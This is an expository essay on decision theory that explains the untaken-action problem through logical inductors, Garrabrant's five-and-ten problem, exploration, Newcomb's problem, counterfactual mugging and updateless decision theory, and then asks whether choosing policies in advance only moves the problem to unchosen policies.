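# Choosing policies in advance to avoid relying on beliefs about untaken actions

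## Why experience leaves beliefs about untaken actions unconstrained

In most versions of decision theory, an agent should work out what would follow from each available action, put a value on the result, and take the action with the highest value. This requires beliefs about every available action, including those the agent goes on to reject, but experience tests only some of these beliefs. Someone who takes one job and turns down another finds out what the first is like and may never find out about the second. A mistaken belief that led them to turn down the second job can last indefinitely, because it keeps them from getting the evidence that would correct it. We can call this the untaken-action problem.

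People judge actions they haven't taken fairly well, mostly by generalising. For example, they know that walking in front of a bus is dangerous without having tried it. A formal theory of rational choice has to explain what justifies such generalisations, and some well-developed theories do not guarantee them.

In one family of proposals, the agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation it might make, instead of comparing actions at the moment of decision. It compares them using the beliefs it had before the observation. Updateless decision theory is the best-known of these proposals. A more recent one is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that judges policies by their worst case. Whether these proposals remove the untaken-action problem or only move it, for instance to beliefs about unchosen policies, depends on what exactly goes wrong with single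 actions. The clearest account of that comes from a model in which an agent's beliefs are prices in a market.

### Beliefs as prices

Ordinary probability theory can fail to define an agent's beliefs about untaken actions even before the agent has learned anything. The theory allows no uncertainty about mathematical facts, and the output of a known program is a mathematical fact, so an agent that is a program and knows its own source code should already know what it will choose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that this leaves some conditional probabilities undefined. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the agent knows it will not take A, both probabilities are zero, and the result is 0/0.

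Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed a reasoner that can remain uncertain about such facts. Their logical inductor treats every sentence of a formal language as an asset. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The day's price is the reasoner's probability, so a price of 75 cents on "this program outputs 5" means a probability of 75%. A slow process of deduction runs alongside the market and proves more sentences each day, but good prices give reasonable probabilities before the proofs arrive. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" should approach 10 cents as n grows, even before anyone has computed the digit.

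Traders constrain the prices. A trader is a betting strategy that a computer can work out in reasonable time (polynomial in the number of days elapsed), and each day it places orders to buy and sell shares in sentences at prices it can observe. Suppose the market priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has at most t times 50 cents at stake until then. Each later share costs 50 cents and is immediately worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation. Their logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices, and they proved that a computable sequence of prices satisfying it exists for any deductive process.

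The logical induction criterion relaxes an older standard of rationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. No limited reasoner could fully meet that standard, because a bookmaker who has worked out one theorem that the reasoner hasn't can construct such a set. The newer criterion requires protection only against strategies that someone could feasibly compute, and only against unlimited losses. It therefore allows temporary errors, and a logical inductor could set every price to zero on the 23rd day.

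Decisions call for a more specialised bet called a conditional contract. This is a bet on one event given another, and it is cancelled without loss to either side if the condition turns out false. Traders can build it from ordinary shares, so it needs no special rule. Suppose the market prices "the agent takes action X" at 2 cents and "the agent takes X and does well" at a tenth of a cent. The conditional probability of doing well given X is the ratio of the second price to the first, or 5%. To bet on it, a trader buys one share of the second sentence for a tenth of a cent and sells one twentieth of a share of the first for the same amount, so the bet costs nothing up front. If the agent takes X and does well, the trader collects a dollar and pays out 5 cents. If the agent takes X and does badly, the trader only pays out the 5 cents. If the agent does something else, both sentences are false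 and nobody pays anything.

A conditional expectation, the average utility to expect given an action, comes from prices of the same kind. For a quantity between 0 and 1, one adds up the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, then multiplies the total by 0.1. Smaller steps give more precision. For example, a quantity known to be 0.5 exceeds the first five thresholds, so the result is 0.5. A natural way for an agent with a logical inductor to choose is to look up the conditional expectation of utility for each action and take the action with the highest.

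### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this natural method can fail on a very easy decision. Each day, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Its output A is either 5 or 10, and its utility is U = A/10. The agent takes 5 if the expected value of U given A = 5 is strictly greater than the expected value given A = 10, and otherwise it takes 10. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which this agent takes 5 forever, so we cannot prove, as one would hope, that every such agent ends up taking 10.

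The construction gives a single trader most of the money in the market at the start. Every day this trader spends its wealth on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking 5 near 0.5 and the expected utility of taking 10 near 0. The rest of the market is too poor to shift these prices much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5. Its utility is then 0.5, just as the contracts on taking 5 had it, so the trader loses nothing on those. The contracts on taking 10 were wildly wrong, but the agent did not take 10 and they lapse. The trader comes out of the round as rich as it went in, and does the same thing the next day. (If the results of one round arrive too late for the next, the trader can restrict itself to a sparser series of days on which they do arrive in time.)

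Even a better-informed trader cannot profit from so bad a price. It could buy utility conditional on taking 10 for almost nothing, when the true figure is 1, but its contracts would lapse too. The logical induction criterion only rules out errors that a trader can exploit for profit, so it allows these prices even though they are wrong every day, forever, rather than on a single day.

The construction proves that satisfying the logical induction criterion does not rule out this failure, however long the agent learns. The same agent might well learn to take 10 with a different distribution of starting wealth, so the construction does not prove that logical inductors generally mislead the agents that use them.

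Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Garrabrant's post, pointed out that provability methods can handle this particular example. Suppose the inductor must give probability 1 to anything already proved and keep its prices consistent with propositional logic. The rule U = A/10 is easy to prove, so the sentence "A is 10 and U is 1" must have the same price as "A is 10", and the expected utility of taking 10 is 1 whatever the rich trader does. Eisenstat therefore saw the example as an illustration of the difficulty more than an instance of it. In the decision problems that motivate the work, the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from past cases, so no proof fixes the price. Another commenter wondered whether the rich trader was representative. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often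 resort to something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but granted that the question is difficult.

Proof alone can also produce this failure. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its world, and searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". It takes 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes 10. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". Given enough time, the agent would find it and take 5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If the sentence were provable, it would therefore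 be true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call such beliefs spurious counterfactuals. The agent avoids an action because it assesses the action as bad, and avoiding it either prevents the agent from testing that assessment or, as in the proof-based case, helps make the assessment true. In a world as simple as the one in the example, an agent that looks for the shortest proofs first will take the ten dollars. But in worlds that are harder to predict, the non-spurious proofs get longer while the spurious ones barely do, so the agent finds a spurious proof first.

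### Learning by trial

One obvious remedy for an agent that never takes 10 is to make it take 10 occasionally. Exploration means taking an option that the agent does not currently judge best, in order to observe what follows. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every action with at least some small probability ε. Garrabrant implements this by adding two clauses to the agent. If the market's probability that the agent will take 5 is below ε, the agent takes 5, and the second clause applies the same rule to 10. Otherwise, the agent compares expected utilities.

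These clauses use the agent's predictions about itself as a source of randomness. If the market gave a very low probability to the agent taking 10, the agent would take 10, and traders could profit from the error. Prices therefore settle where the agent takes the neglected action about as often as ε requires, on days that no efficient trader can predict. The rich trader's scheme then fails, because the contracts come due each time the agent takes 10, and a trader that sold utility at a price near 0 has to pay out on a utility of 1. Garrabrant's exploring agent converges to taking 10 on all but a proportion ε of days.

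The agent has to actually carry out the trials. A commenter on the post asked whether it would be enough to fund some traders to bet on every action, so that the market always gave each action probability at least ε, without the agent having to take it. Eisenstat answered that the misleading trader loses money only if the condition of its contract comes true, not when the market merely expects that it might. The trials also have to be unpredictable, for a related reason. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if the agent can tell it will not explore today, it can treat today as a different kind of case and ignore what past trials showed. *Predictable Exploration*, a note on the alternative, similarly concludes that when the logical inductor can predict which action the agent will take, its conditional expectations for the other actions are not guaranteed to be good.

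The first problem with exploration is that trials can do harm. An agent that makes many decisions, and takes a bad action in a fixed share of them, will sooner or later do something disastrous. The rate of trials can fall towards zero over time, but if there is an easily described series of days on which the agent never explores, a rich trader can push prices to bad values on only those days.

Economists who design decision markets face the same trade-off with human forecasters. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option and a decision maker then picks one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that nobody can properly score a forecast about an option that the decision maker did not pick, which leaves room for experts to manipulate the choice. The established solution is to give every option some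 chance of selection, but the decision maker must then sometimes take an option that the forecasts rate as inferior. Making that chance tiny doesn't solve the problem, because rewards become highly variable and the decision maker's worst-case loss grows. Wang and Pfeiffer instead propose scoring experts on a proxy, such as a private signal held by the decision maker that correlates with the quality of an option. With a suitable proxy, the decision maker can get evidence about an option without taking it, and can always choose the option that looks best. The five-and-ten agent has no such proxy, so it can test the rich trader's claims about taking 10 only by taking 10.

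Garrabrant considers a second problem with exploration more serious. An exploring agent may take an action because it looks best or because the agent is exploring, and the consequences may depend on which. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's character, or its source code, and wants someone who would not steal. If the applicant steals only as a rare, random exploration, the theft might be very profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or dismisses it as an isolated event. An applicant that stole habitually would not have been hired. The agent therefore learns the value of stealing unpredictably, but uses that value to decide whether to steal routinely.

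The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Garrabrant imagines an exploring agent facing an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating. Its random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they go unpunished and earn a higher payoff, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict defection and defects too. The agent never connects the resulting drop in its payoff with its own choices, because on any given day its exploratory moves are independent of what the opponent does.

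### Newcomb's problem

Cases like these descend from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A highly reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the person would take both. One argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, so taking both adds $1,000 in either case. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so leave with $1 million, while people who take both leave with $1,000.

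Garrabrant's version puts the agent's own market in the place of the predictor. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its utility is now

U = (A + 100·P(A=5)) / 1000,

where P(A=5) is the price that its own logical inductor sets on the agent taking 5. There is a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one for being the sort of agent that the market expects to take 5. At the two extremes of the market's prediction, the payoffs are as follows.

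| | Agent takes 5 | Agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market certain of 5 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Market certain of 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Within each row, taking 10 is better than taking 5 by 0.005. But an agent with a steady habit can't stay in whichever cell it prefers, because the market learns the habit. Ignoring exploration, an agent that always takes 5 gets 0.105, and one that always takes 10 gets 0.010.

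The exploring agent nonetheless settles on 10. Suppose it starts by taking 5 almost every day, and the market predicts this. On the rare days when it tries 10, the price P(A=5) is as high as on any other day, because the market can't predict which days those will be. These trials bring in about 0.110, compared with the usual 0.105, so the conditional expectation for 10 rises above that for 5 and the agent switches. As the market comes to predict 10, the price of "A is 5" falls and the large reward disappears. Occasional trials of 5 now bring in about 0.005, compared with 0.010 for 10, so the agent has no reason to switch back. With ε at 1%, it averages about 0.011 a day, whereas an agent that usually took 5 and explored at the same rate would average 0.104.

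The agent in this example regularly tries both actions, and the market's prices accurately predict the results. Some decision theorists would add that the agent is choosing correctly, since on any one day the price is fixed and taking 10 gives a larger reward. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure because the agent misses the large reward. An agent built to take 5 would do almost ten times as well in the same environment.

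Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails for the reason Garrabrant gave, and that randomising over actions would fix this, but they find it unsatisfactory to require rational agents to randomise. Their agent instead tests hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, and may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if the tests show that the actual rewards fall short of those promised. They prove that if some option reliably yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent will come to receive at least that much on average. Their agents therefore learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

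The proof assumes a predictor that foresees every choice, including tests, so the million is there whenever the agent takes only the closed box. Garrabrant's market doesn't foresee each choice, so when it expects 10, a one-off test of 5 yields 0.005. Taking 10 guarantees 0.010 whatever the market expects, which is more than taking 5 guarantees. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent in that position will ever reach 0.105.

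### Three requirements on the value of an option

The cases above fail to meet different requirements for the value an agent gives an option. That value must be defined, evidence must be able to correct it, and it must reflect the right dependence between the choice and the outcome.

An agent that is certain of its own choice computes 0/0 for the alternative, which is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the same problem can arise when an agent evaluates whole policies by conditioning on having adopted them, since every policy but one has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the undefined value by stipulating that a conditional probability equals 1 when its condition has probability zero, which suits their theorems but would be useless for choosing between actions. A little uncertainty about its own choice also gives the agent a number, but the number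 can be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it judges going right by what happens to malfunctioning agents.

In the market version of the five-and-ten problem, the market's estimate of the value of taking 10 is well defined but stays near 0 forever because there is no evidence about it. Exploration supplies that evidence, and so would a proxy like the one Wang and Pfeiffer use, where one exists.

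The exploring agent in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem has defined values that evidence corrects daily. These values describe what happens when the agent departs from its habit on a single day, but the agent uses them to decide what its habit should be. What would count as the right dependence is disputed. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against it. This rules out some answers but doesn't settle the case, because the exploring agent arrived at 10 by following its conditional expectations.

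Reasoning from the description of a problem instead of from trials can also mislead an agent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the certain 0.5 can correctly work out that the condition for the payment of 1 holds, and may feel that it is missing out. But the second option pays 0 every time the agent takes it, as a few trials would show. In Garrabrant's problem, it is the trials that mislead, because the reward they show for taking 10 disappears once taking 10 becomes the agent's habit.

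## Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint

In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, each day's evidence favours taking 10, although an agent with a steady habit of taking 5 earns about ten times as much. If the agent could choose a habit instead of each day's action, it would do better to choose 5. It can get this result by asking which policy it would have wanted to follow, based on an earlier state of belief, and then doing what that policy assigns to its present situation. We can call this earlier state the choosing standpoint. A choice made from it is updateless, because the agent compares its options without first updating its beliefs on the current observation.

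In 1994, the philosopher David Gauthier argued for choosing between whole policies. Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with a proposal by the computer engineer Wei Dai in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with smaller sums. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. The agent knows all this and sees that the coin has landed heads.

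| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 (half of −$10 plus half of $100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent chooses by these values, so it pays even after seeing heads. An agent that updates on heads considers only the first column, where paying costs $10 and brings nothing in return, so it refuses.

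The two agents can agree on every fact, but they disagree about whether the tails column should still count. The agent that refuses is right that it will never receive the $100, and no further evidence would change its mind.

In Nesov's account, the agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed, so it never had a chance to sign a contract to pay. The earlier standpoint from which it chooses a policy is therefore hypothetical. One commenter on the post defended paying, arguing that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y comes up. Another replied that the agent had already lost the coin toss and that paying now could not raise its chance of a prize.

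Another objection is that some priors favor refusing. Suppose there is a second predictor, which gives $100 to any agent that would refuse to pay the first. If the agent expects to meet the second predictor with probability p and the first otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 45(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Defenders of paying answered that the example stipulates that the agent has met the first predictor, and that there is no particular reason to expect the second. That seems right for most priors, but it makes the case for paying depend on how much weight the prior gives to situations the agent isn't in.

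### Dai's two formulas

For an agent that has observed o, the first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, recommends the action a that maximises

E(u | my policy maps o to a),

where u is the agent's utility and E is an expectation under its prior. The observation appears here only as part of a description of the policy. The agent does not condition on having observed o, so situations in which it would have observed something else keep their full weight. In counterfactual mugging, the formula gives $45 for paying after heads and $0 for refusing, even though the agent has already seen heads.

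Dai originally described the agent as a program that receives its memories and sensory data as input, and the world as another program that runs the agent as a subroutine. The agent compares what would happen in the world program if it returned different outputs on this input. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program with two branches. The heads branch runs the agent, and the tails branch runs the predictor, which tries to work out what the agent would return after heads. Each branch has a weight of one half, whichever one the agent is in.

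The predictor need not be perfect. With the sums above, paying is better whenever it raises the chance that the predictor foresees payment by more than ten percentage points, because a ten-point increase in the chance of winning $100 is worth $10. But the agent needs a way to estimate that increase. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of each output, and left open how it would work.

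An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent states a probability that each ball will be red before someone draws it. The agent earns more for accurate probabilities, on a logarithmic scale. The best policy, judged from the prior, is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining. After one red ball is drawn, that proportion is 4/9, which an agent that updates would also state. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the general point that the best policy is often to act as if one had updated, and an agent that chooses policies can do so when that is the better policy.

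Whether the agent should pay can depend on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging by using a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If, after tails, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done having seen those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. Suppose instead that, after tails, the predictor awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it sees, because being willing to pay after one run of practice tosses raises its chance of the prize whenever the final toss lands tails, even after a quite different run.

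The second version of the theory, UDT 1.1, differs in what the agent compares. It recommends finding the policy π that maximises

E(u | my policy is π)

and then taking the action that π assigns to the current observation. Dai introduced this version in 2010 after finding problems in which the original went wrong.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must press a red or green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

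The best policy is to press green both times, which earns $10. Pressing red both times earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn $0. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies and finds the best one. A UDT 1.0 agent considers one policy-point at a time, meaning the action assigned to one observation, so it has to estimate what it does at the other. Suppose its prior treats the two presses as independent and gives a 90% chance that the other press is red. Pressing green is then worth 10% of $10, or $1, and pressing red is worth 90% of $5, or $4.50, so the agent presses red. The same calculation applies to the other press, so the agent ends up with $5, and its belief that the other press would be red turns out to be true.

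The agent would have chosen green if its prior had given a 90% chance that the two presses would match, whichever button it pressed, because green would then have been worth $9 and red $4.50. It would also have succeeded if the experimenter had not told it which press was which, because a single policy-point would then have determined both. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, compares the difference to the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who doubts the other will turn up does better to hunt alone. A UDT 1.1 agent can always coordinate with itself on the equivalent of hunting the stag.

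### What else the agent has to get right

Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint still leaves open how the agent should judge what depends on that policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows this with two cases of blackmail. In the first, a researcher who can reliably predict an agent can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing. But if the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus. An agent that chooses its policy in advance therefore chooses to refuse, and in this case refusing costs it nothing.

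In the other case, the researcher bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's source code made before the agent could change itself. Suppose the agent compares policies by what they would cause, as causal decision theory recommends. It reasons that no policy it adopts now can affect the old copy, so the researcher's prediction will be the same either way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that this agent pays even though it is choosing between policies. An agent using Dai's approach refuses, because it treats its own decision and the old copy's behaviour as results of the same computation.

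Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make a similar point about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. An agent that judges policies by what they cause will prefer to take both boxes from any standpoint after its birth, because nothing it does can still affect the forecast. If it instead judges policies by conditional expectation, as in Dai's formulas, it will prefer to take only the closed box, since people who adopt that policy can expect to find the million. The benefit of an earlier standpoint therefore depends on which dependencies the agent recognises from there.

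### A predictor that lacks one of the agent's facts

Garrabrant presents the untaken-action problem as one of two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors. The other is a relative of counterfactual mugging. Each day a random bit b is 0 or 1, and the agent knows which. A predictor with far more computing power does not know the bit and considers both values equally likely. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

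U = (A + b·100·Q(A=5 | b=0)) / 1000,

where A is the number it takes and Q(A=5 | b=0) is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the agent can get a large reward, but only for what it would have done had the bit been 0.

The predictor is so powerful in order to remove the earlier difficulty with exploration: unlike the market in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, it can foresee the agent's trials. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. If its predictions are perfect, the four possible policies have these results:

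| Action if b = 0 | Action if b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. An agent that evaluates its actions after taking the bit as given will not follow this policy. If the bit is 0, the large reward is unavailable, and taking 10 earns 0.005 more than taking 5. If the bit is 1, the large reward depends on what the agent would do if the bit were 0. Its present action does not change that, so taking 10 again earns 0.005 more. The agent therefore takes 10 every day and averages 0.010.

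More accurate beliefs about the current action would not help, because these beliefs are already correct. More trials would not help either, because trying 5 on days when the bit is 0 results in a small loss, and the corresponding gain comes only on days when the bit is 1. An agent that compares its actions separately for each value of the bit never weighs the gain against the loss.

Before the bit is known, a policy of taking 5 when the bit is 0 is worth 0.0475 more on average than taking 10 there, because it loses 0.005 half the time and gains 0.1 the other half. Both of Dai's formulas give this answer. UDT 1.0 evaluates only a single action, but it does so under the prior, which still includes both values of the bit. The hidden-bit problem therefore requires the earlier standpoint, while the two-button problem requires choosing the whole policy at once.

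Garrabrant argues that such situations are common in ordinary life. Someone who has no secret may still decline to answer questions, even though this hurts them somewhat socially, so that declining gives nothing away when they do have one. Poker players face the same consideration when they decide how to play a weak hand, because their habits with weak hands affect how opponents respond to strong ones. Garrabrant also objects that an agent which expects to take 10 either way would, before learning the bit, want to commit to taking 5 when the bit is 0, and so would prefer to replace its own decision theory. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents following either of Dai's formulas have no such preference.

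### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

The agent could overcome Garrabrant's obstacle if it could return to the beliefs it held before it learned the bit and use them to choose a policy. A Bayesian agent can do this because it starts with one probability distribution, its prior, over all the ways the world might turn out, and forms each later belief by conditioning the prior on what it has observed. The prior therefore covers every observation the agent might make and determines the beliefs it would hold afterwards.

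A logical inductor's beliefs do not come from a starting distribution in this way. Trading also moves its prices, so tomorrow's prices need not equal today's prices conditioned on what the inductor learns in between. Garrabrant says updateless choice is not available here because there is no prior behind the current prices for the agent to go back to. An earlier proposal, universal inductors, was meant to provide one, but Garrabrant says it does not work for this purpose.

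The agent could use the prices from an early day as a substitute, but the logical induction criterion guarantees almost nothing about the prices on any particular early day. Demski and colleagues point out that the first prices can be almost anything, because the inductor has done so little computation. A policy chosen from them would be just as arbitrary. Waiting for better prices creates another problem because, as Demski observes, thinking for longer is a kind of updating. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, an agent that thinks for long enough works out the fact before it has chosen a policy.

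### Conditioning on one's own policy

Both of Dai's formulas are conditional expectations, so they still require beliefs about options that the agent will not take. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the mathematical intuition in UDT 1.0 has to supply a probability for every possible course of events given each pairing of an input with an output. In UDT 1.1, it has to do so given each policy, which is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. With ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are 20 pairings but 1,024 policies.

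The agent will follow only one of those policies, so it is unclear what it means to condition on "my policy is π". The statement looks trivially true if π is the policy that the agent's own calculation picks out, and contradictory if π is any other policy. Conditioning on it in the second case gives 0/0, the same problem that arises when an agent knows its own choice and conditions on a different one.

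Demski and colleagues answer that inside the expectation, "my policy" is a symbol in the agent's own language. The agent uses it to refer to whatever its calculation will produce, much as someone halfway through a long sum can refer to "the total" without knowing it. The policy π, by contrast, is written out in full for the agent as a table of observations and actions. Someone who had finished the calculation could tell whether the two match, but an agent that does not yet know the details of its policy cannot, so for that agent the sentence "my policy is π" is neither trivial nor contradictory. The sentence can have a probability strictly between zero and one, in which case the expected utility given that sentence is well defined.

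This is still somewhat circular, because the calculation that produces the agent's policy refers to that policy. Demski and colleagues note that quines, programs that can reproduce their own source code, can resolve this. Giving the agent the necessary uncertainty about its own choice is harder. A Bayesian agent has a prior, but if it knows its own code, it isn't uncertain about what it will choose. A logical inductor can be uncertain about its choice, but it lacks the kind of prior the formulas require.

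The agent also cannot work out what to expect from each policy just by being uncertain which one it will follow. In counterfactual mugging, it needs a probability that the predictor foresees payment if its policy is to pay, and another if its policy is to refuse. In the hidden-bit problem, a UDT 1.1 agent needs an expected utility for each of the table's four rows, three of which describe policies it will not follow.

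## Whether unchosen policies raise the same problem

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that compares policies needs a value for paying and a value for refusing, although it will follow only one of these policies. The agent choosing between five and ten dollars was in much the same position. The relocation argument concludes that choosing a policy in advance moves the untaken-action problem to unchosen policies without solving it. It has three premises:

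1. To choose from a menu of policies, an agent needs a value for each of them.
2. The agent follows only one of these policies.
3. Betting losses correct a conditional belief only if its condition comes true.

If all three conditions hold, betting losses never correct the agent's beliefs about the policies it rejects. The agent can then be as wrong about the values of those policies as about the values of untaken actions.

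This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author puts it in this form. The first premise comes from Dai's second formula, which requires the expected utility given "my policy is π" for every policy π. The second follows from the definition of a policy, since two different policies assign different actions to at least one observation. The third comes from Garrabrant's work on conditional contracts, which lapse when the agent doesn't take the action they are conditional on.

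The third premise also has a counterpart for agents that use Bayesian updating instead of a market. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments and maximises expected reward. They note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take.

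The conclusion is only a comparison. The argument applies to agents that have to learn what their policies lead to, whereas an agent that knows the rules of counterfactual mugging can work out the value of both policies without trying them.

### What one run shows about other policies

An agent follows one policy, but what happens to it may be evidence about several. Suppose a commuter sees each morning whether it is raining and then chooses between the bus and a bicycle. There are four possible policies: always take the bus, always cycle, take the bus only in rain, and cycle only in rain. A bus ride on a rainy morning fits both "always take the bus" and "take the bus only in rain". Leike and Hutter call a history consistent with a policy if the policy prescribes every action in it.

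If the length of the journey depends only on the weather and the vehicle, the wet bus ride is equally good evidence about both policies. Someone who takes the bus for a month and then cycles for a month, with some rain in each, has data on all four combinations of weather and vehicle, so they can calculate the value of every policy, including the two mixed ones they never followed. The number of policies grows with the number of possible observations, but when there are two actions, following two policies is still enough, because always taking the first action and always taking the second together cover every pairing of an observation with an action.

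Off-policy learning means following one policy while learning the value of another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that typically learns the value of the best policy while following a different one. So in ordinary environments, unchosen policies add nothing to the original problem. The agent still needs evidence about each action at each observation, and a commuter who never cycles lacks some of the evidence needed to value three of the four policies.

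Counterfactual mugging is different because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads, which its history does not include. Suppose the predictor offers the agent tea or coffee after tails, and the drink affects nothing. The agent then has two actions after each result, so there are again four policies. If it sees tails and takes tea, its history is consistent with two of them: paying after heads and taking tea after tails, or refusing after heads and taking tea after tails. The first policy brings $100 in this situation and the second brings nothing.

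An agent that credits the payoff to both policies will make a systematic mistake. Suppose it has been paying after heads and has received $100 after each tails. It credits the $100 to refusing as well, so refusing appears to be worth $50 on average and paying $45. If it switches to refusing, it gets nothing after tails and credits nothing to either policy, so paying appears to be worth −$5 and refusing $0. In both cases refusing looks $5 better, although paying is $45 better. Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem has the same structure. A day on which the bit is 1 and the agent takes 10 is consistent with two policies, with utilities of 0.110 and 0.010 on such days.

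The agent could avoid this mistake by following each policy for many rounds, if the predictor responded to whichever policy the agent was following. But the agent would then be learning about each policy by following it, which is the only way to learn about a policy according to the relocation argument.

### Defined values and accurate values

Another reply is that the agent doesn't yet know which policy it will choose, so it can give every policy a positive probability. The values of unchosen policies are then defined, but they can still be arbitrary. If a market prices "my policy is to refuse" at 1 cent, the price of "my policy is to refuse and I do well" can be anything from zero to 1 cent, so the probability of doing well given that policy can be anything from 0% to 100%.

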